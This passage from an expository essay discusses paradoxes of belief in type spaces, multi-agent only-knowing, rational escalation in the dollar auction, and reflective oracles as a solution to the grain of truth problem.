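Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed in 2006 that a space of types may have to leave out beliefs that are easy to describe. Their paradox concerns the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." A player *believes* a statement if it is true in every state they consider possible. They *assume* it if the states they consider possible are exactly the states in which it is true. Assuming a statement is therefore much like *only knowing* it.

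Suppose Ann is in a state x where the sentence is true and she considers at least one of Bob's states possible. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. In each of Bob's states that Ann considers possible, Bob considers exactly the states in D possible.

If x belongs to D, then Bob considers x possible in all of those states. His assumption is then right in all of them, so Ann does not believe it is wrong, and x does not belong to D. If x does not belong to D, then Bob's assumption is right in some state of his that Ann considers possible, so he considers x possible in that state. But he considers only states in D possible, so x belongs to D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no model contains x. A model therefore cannot have a state for every assumption about it that first-order logic can express.

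Abramsky and Zvesper show that this paradox is a two-person form of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Combining Ann's beliefs about Bob with Bob's beliefs about Ann gives a relation between Ann's states, to which the one-person argument applies. They also trace the contradiction to negation. The argument proves that every operation on statements has a fixed point, meaning a statement equivalent to the result of applying the operation to it, but no statement is equivalent to its own negation. Operations built without negation are monotone, and under suitable conditions the Knaster–Tarski theorem gives them a fixed point. Consistent with this, Brandenburger and Keisler found a complete model for a language that includes "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes" but leaves out "not".

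The logic of only knowing is also difficult to extend to several agents. Halpern and Lakemeyer imagine that all Jack knows about Jill is that she knows the premises of the earlier inference about Tweety. He may then want to infer that she also knows its conclusion. In Levesque's logic for one agent, a world specifies only which basic statements are true, and any set of worlds can be exactly the set that the agent considers possible. The worlds Jack considers possible must also specify what Jill believes, which may include beliefs about Jack. If every set of such worlds had to be a possible state of belief for both Jack and Jill, the problem of counting types would return.

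Halpern and Lakemeyer had each independently proposed a logic for several agents, and together they found problems with both. They then gave axioms with the properties they wanted, and a semantics to match. They considered this semantics less natural than they would have liked, and left open whether a more natural one existed.

### Escalation in the dollar auction

A game with simple rules can also require players to reason about an endless future. In the dollar auction, which Martin Shubik described in 1971, two bidders take turns either adding $1 to their own bid or giving up. When one gives up, the other wins the prize, but both pay what they have bid. Suppose the prize is worth $10. After twenty turns each, Alice and Bob have both bid twice its value, but spending another dollar still looks worthwhile to either of them if it will make the other give up.

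Shubik considered such escalation paradoxical, and other authors have called it irrational. Lescanne and Perrinel (2018), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, argue that it can be rational. They find two *subgame perfect equilibria*, pairs of plans in which neither player could do better, from any position in the game, by changing only their own plan. In one, Alice always continues and Bob always gives up, and in the other the roles are reversed. In the first, Alice can win the prize with one more dollar because Bob will give up, while another bid would only add to Bob's loss because Alice will continue. It is not an equilibrium for both to always give up, because Alice could then win a $10 prize for $1.

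The proof assumes that the plans are in equilibrium from the next position onwards and checks that the current choice is best. The same check applies at every position, so the proof needs no last move. Lescanne and Perrinel also require that, from every position, the game end after finitely many moves if the players follow their plans. They define ending from a single position inductively, and the requirement that this hold at every position coinductively. They were at first convinced that both players always giving up was an equilibrium, and changed their minds only after failing to prove it with Coq, a proof-checking program.

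Lescanne and Perrinel also claim that infinite games require coinduction, because cutting a game short cannot even approximate the answer. This seems too strong for the dollar auction. Suppose the bidders' money is limited and Alice can make the last bid. She will make it, because it wins her the prize. Bob therefore gives up one turn earlier, so Alice should bid on the turn before that, and so on back to the start. Ordinary backward induction gives one of the two equilibria in this case, and the other if Bob can make the last bid. Lescanne and Perrinel report that earlier authors who limited the bidders' money concluded that both should give up immediately, but that conclusion presumably depends on a different rule for ending the game.

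The word "rational" is also disputable. If both players follow the same equilibrium, there is at most one bid. Escalation happens when Alice follows the equilibrium in which Bob gives up and Bob follows the one in which Alice gives up, so at every turn each wrongly expects the other to give up. Lescanne and Perrinel call both players rational because each of their choices belongs to some equilibrium. They cite Halpern and Robert Stalnaker as disagreeing with the common view that choosing such an equilibrium is rational.

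This standard does not require the players to learn. Suppose Alice plans to bid once more and then give up if Bob continues. The bid is worth making only if the chance that he will give up now is more than 10 per cent. After seeing him continue twenty times, she has good reason to think it is lower.

### Agents that consult the same oracle

Bayesian players learn from each other's moves only if realizability holds, which is hard to ensure when agents predict each other. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. Solving it means finding a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players whose priors cover the whole class.

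*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, 2016) uses a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, one can ask whether it outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

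A program can ask an oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so an oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Negation made Ann's state impossible, but with probabilities it becomes the equation x = 1 − x, which has the solution x = ½.

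The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which relies on continuity and convexity rather than monotonicity. The fixed point makes the agents' predictions and actions consistent, but it is not a greatest fixed point, and there may be several. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. It is consistent for both to keep left or for both to keep right. It is also consistent for each to toss a fair coin, because a driver who expects the other to do so has no reason to prefer either side. None of these solutions contains the others, so there is no greatest one to choose. The drivers also have to consult the same oracle, since with different oracles one driver could expect left and the other right.

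With such an oracle, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy as well as the Bayes-optimal ones. Agents like AIXI can then treat each other as part of the environment without violating realizability. Bayes-optimal agents may still never learn to act well in an unknown environment, but agents that use Thompson sampling come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy.

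Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They show, among other things, that Bayesian players of a known repeated game also converge. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one by giving provisional answers and revising each only finitely many times. An agent that relies on these answers will eventually have the right answer to any given question, though in general it cannot tell when that has happened.
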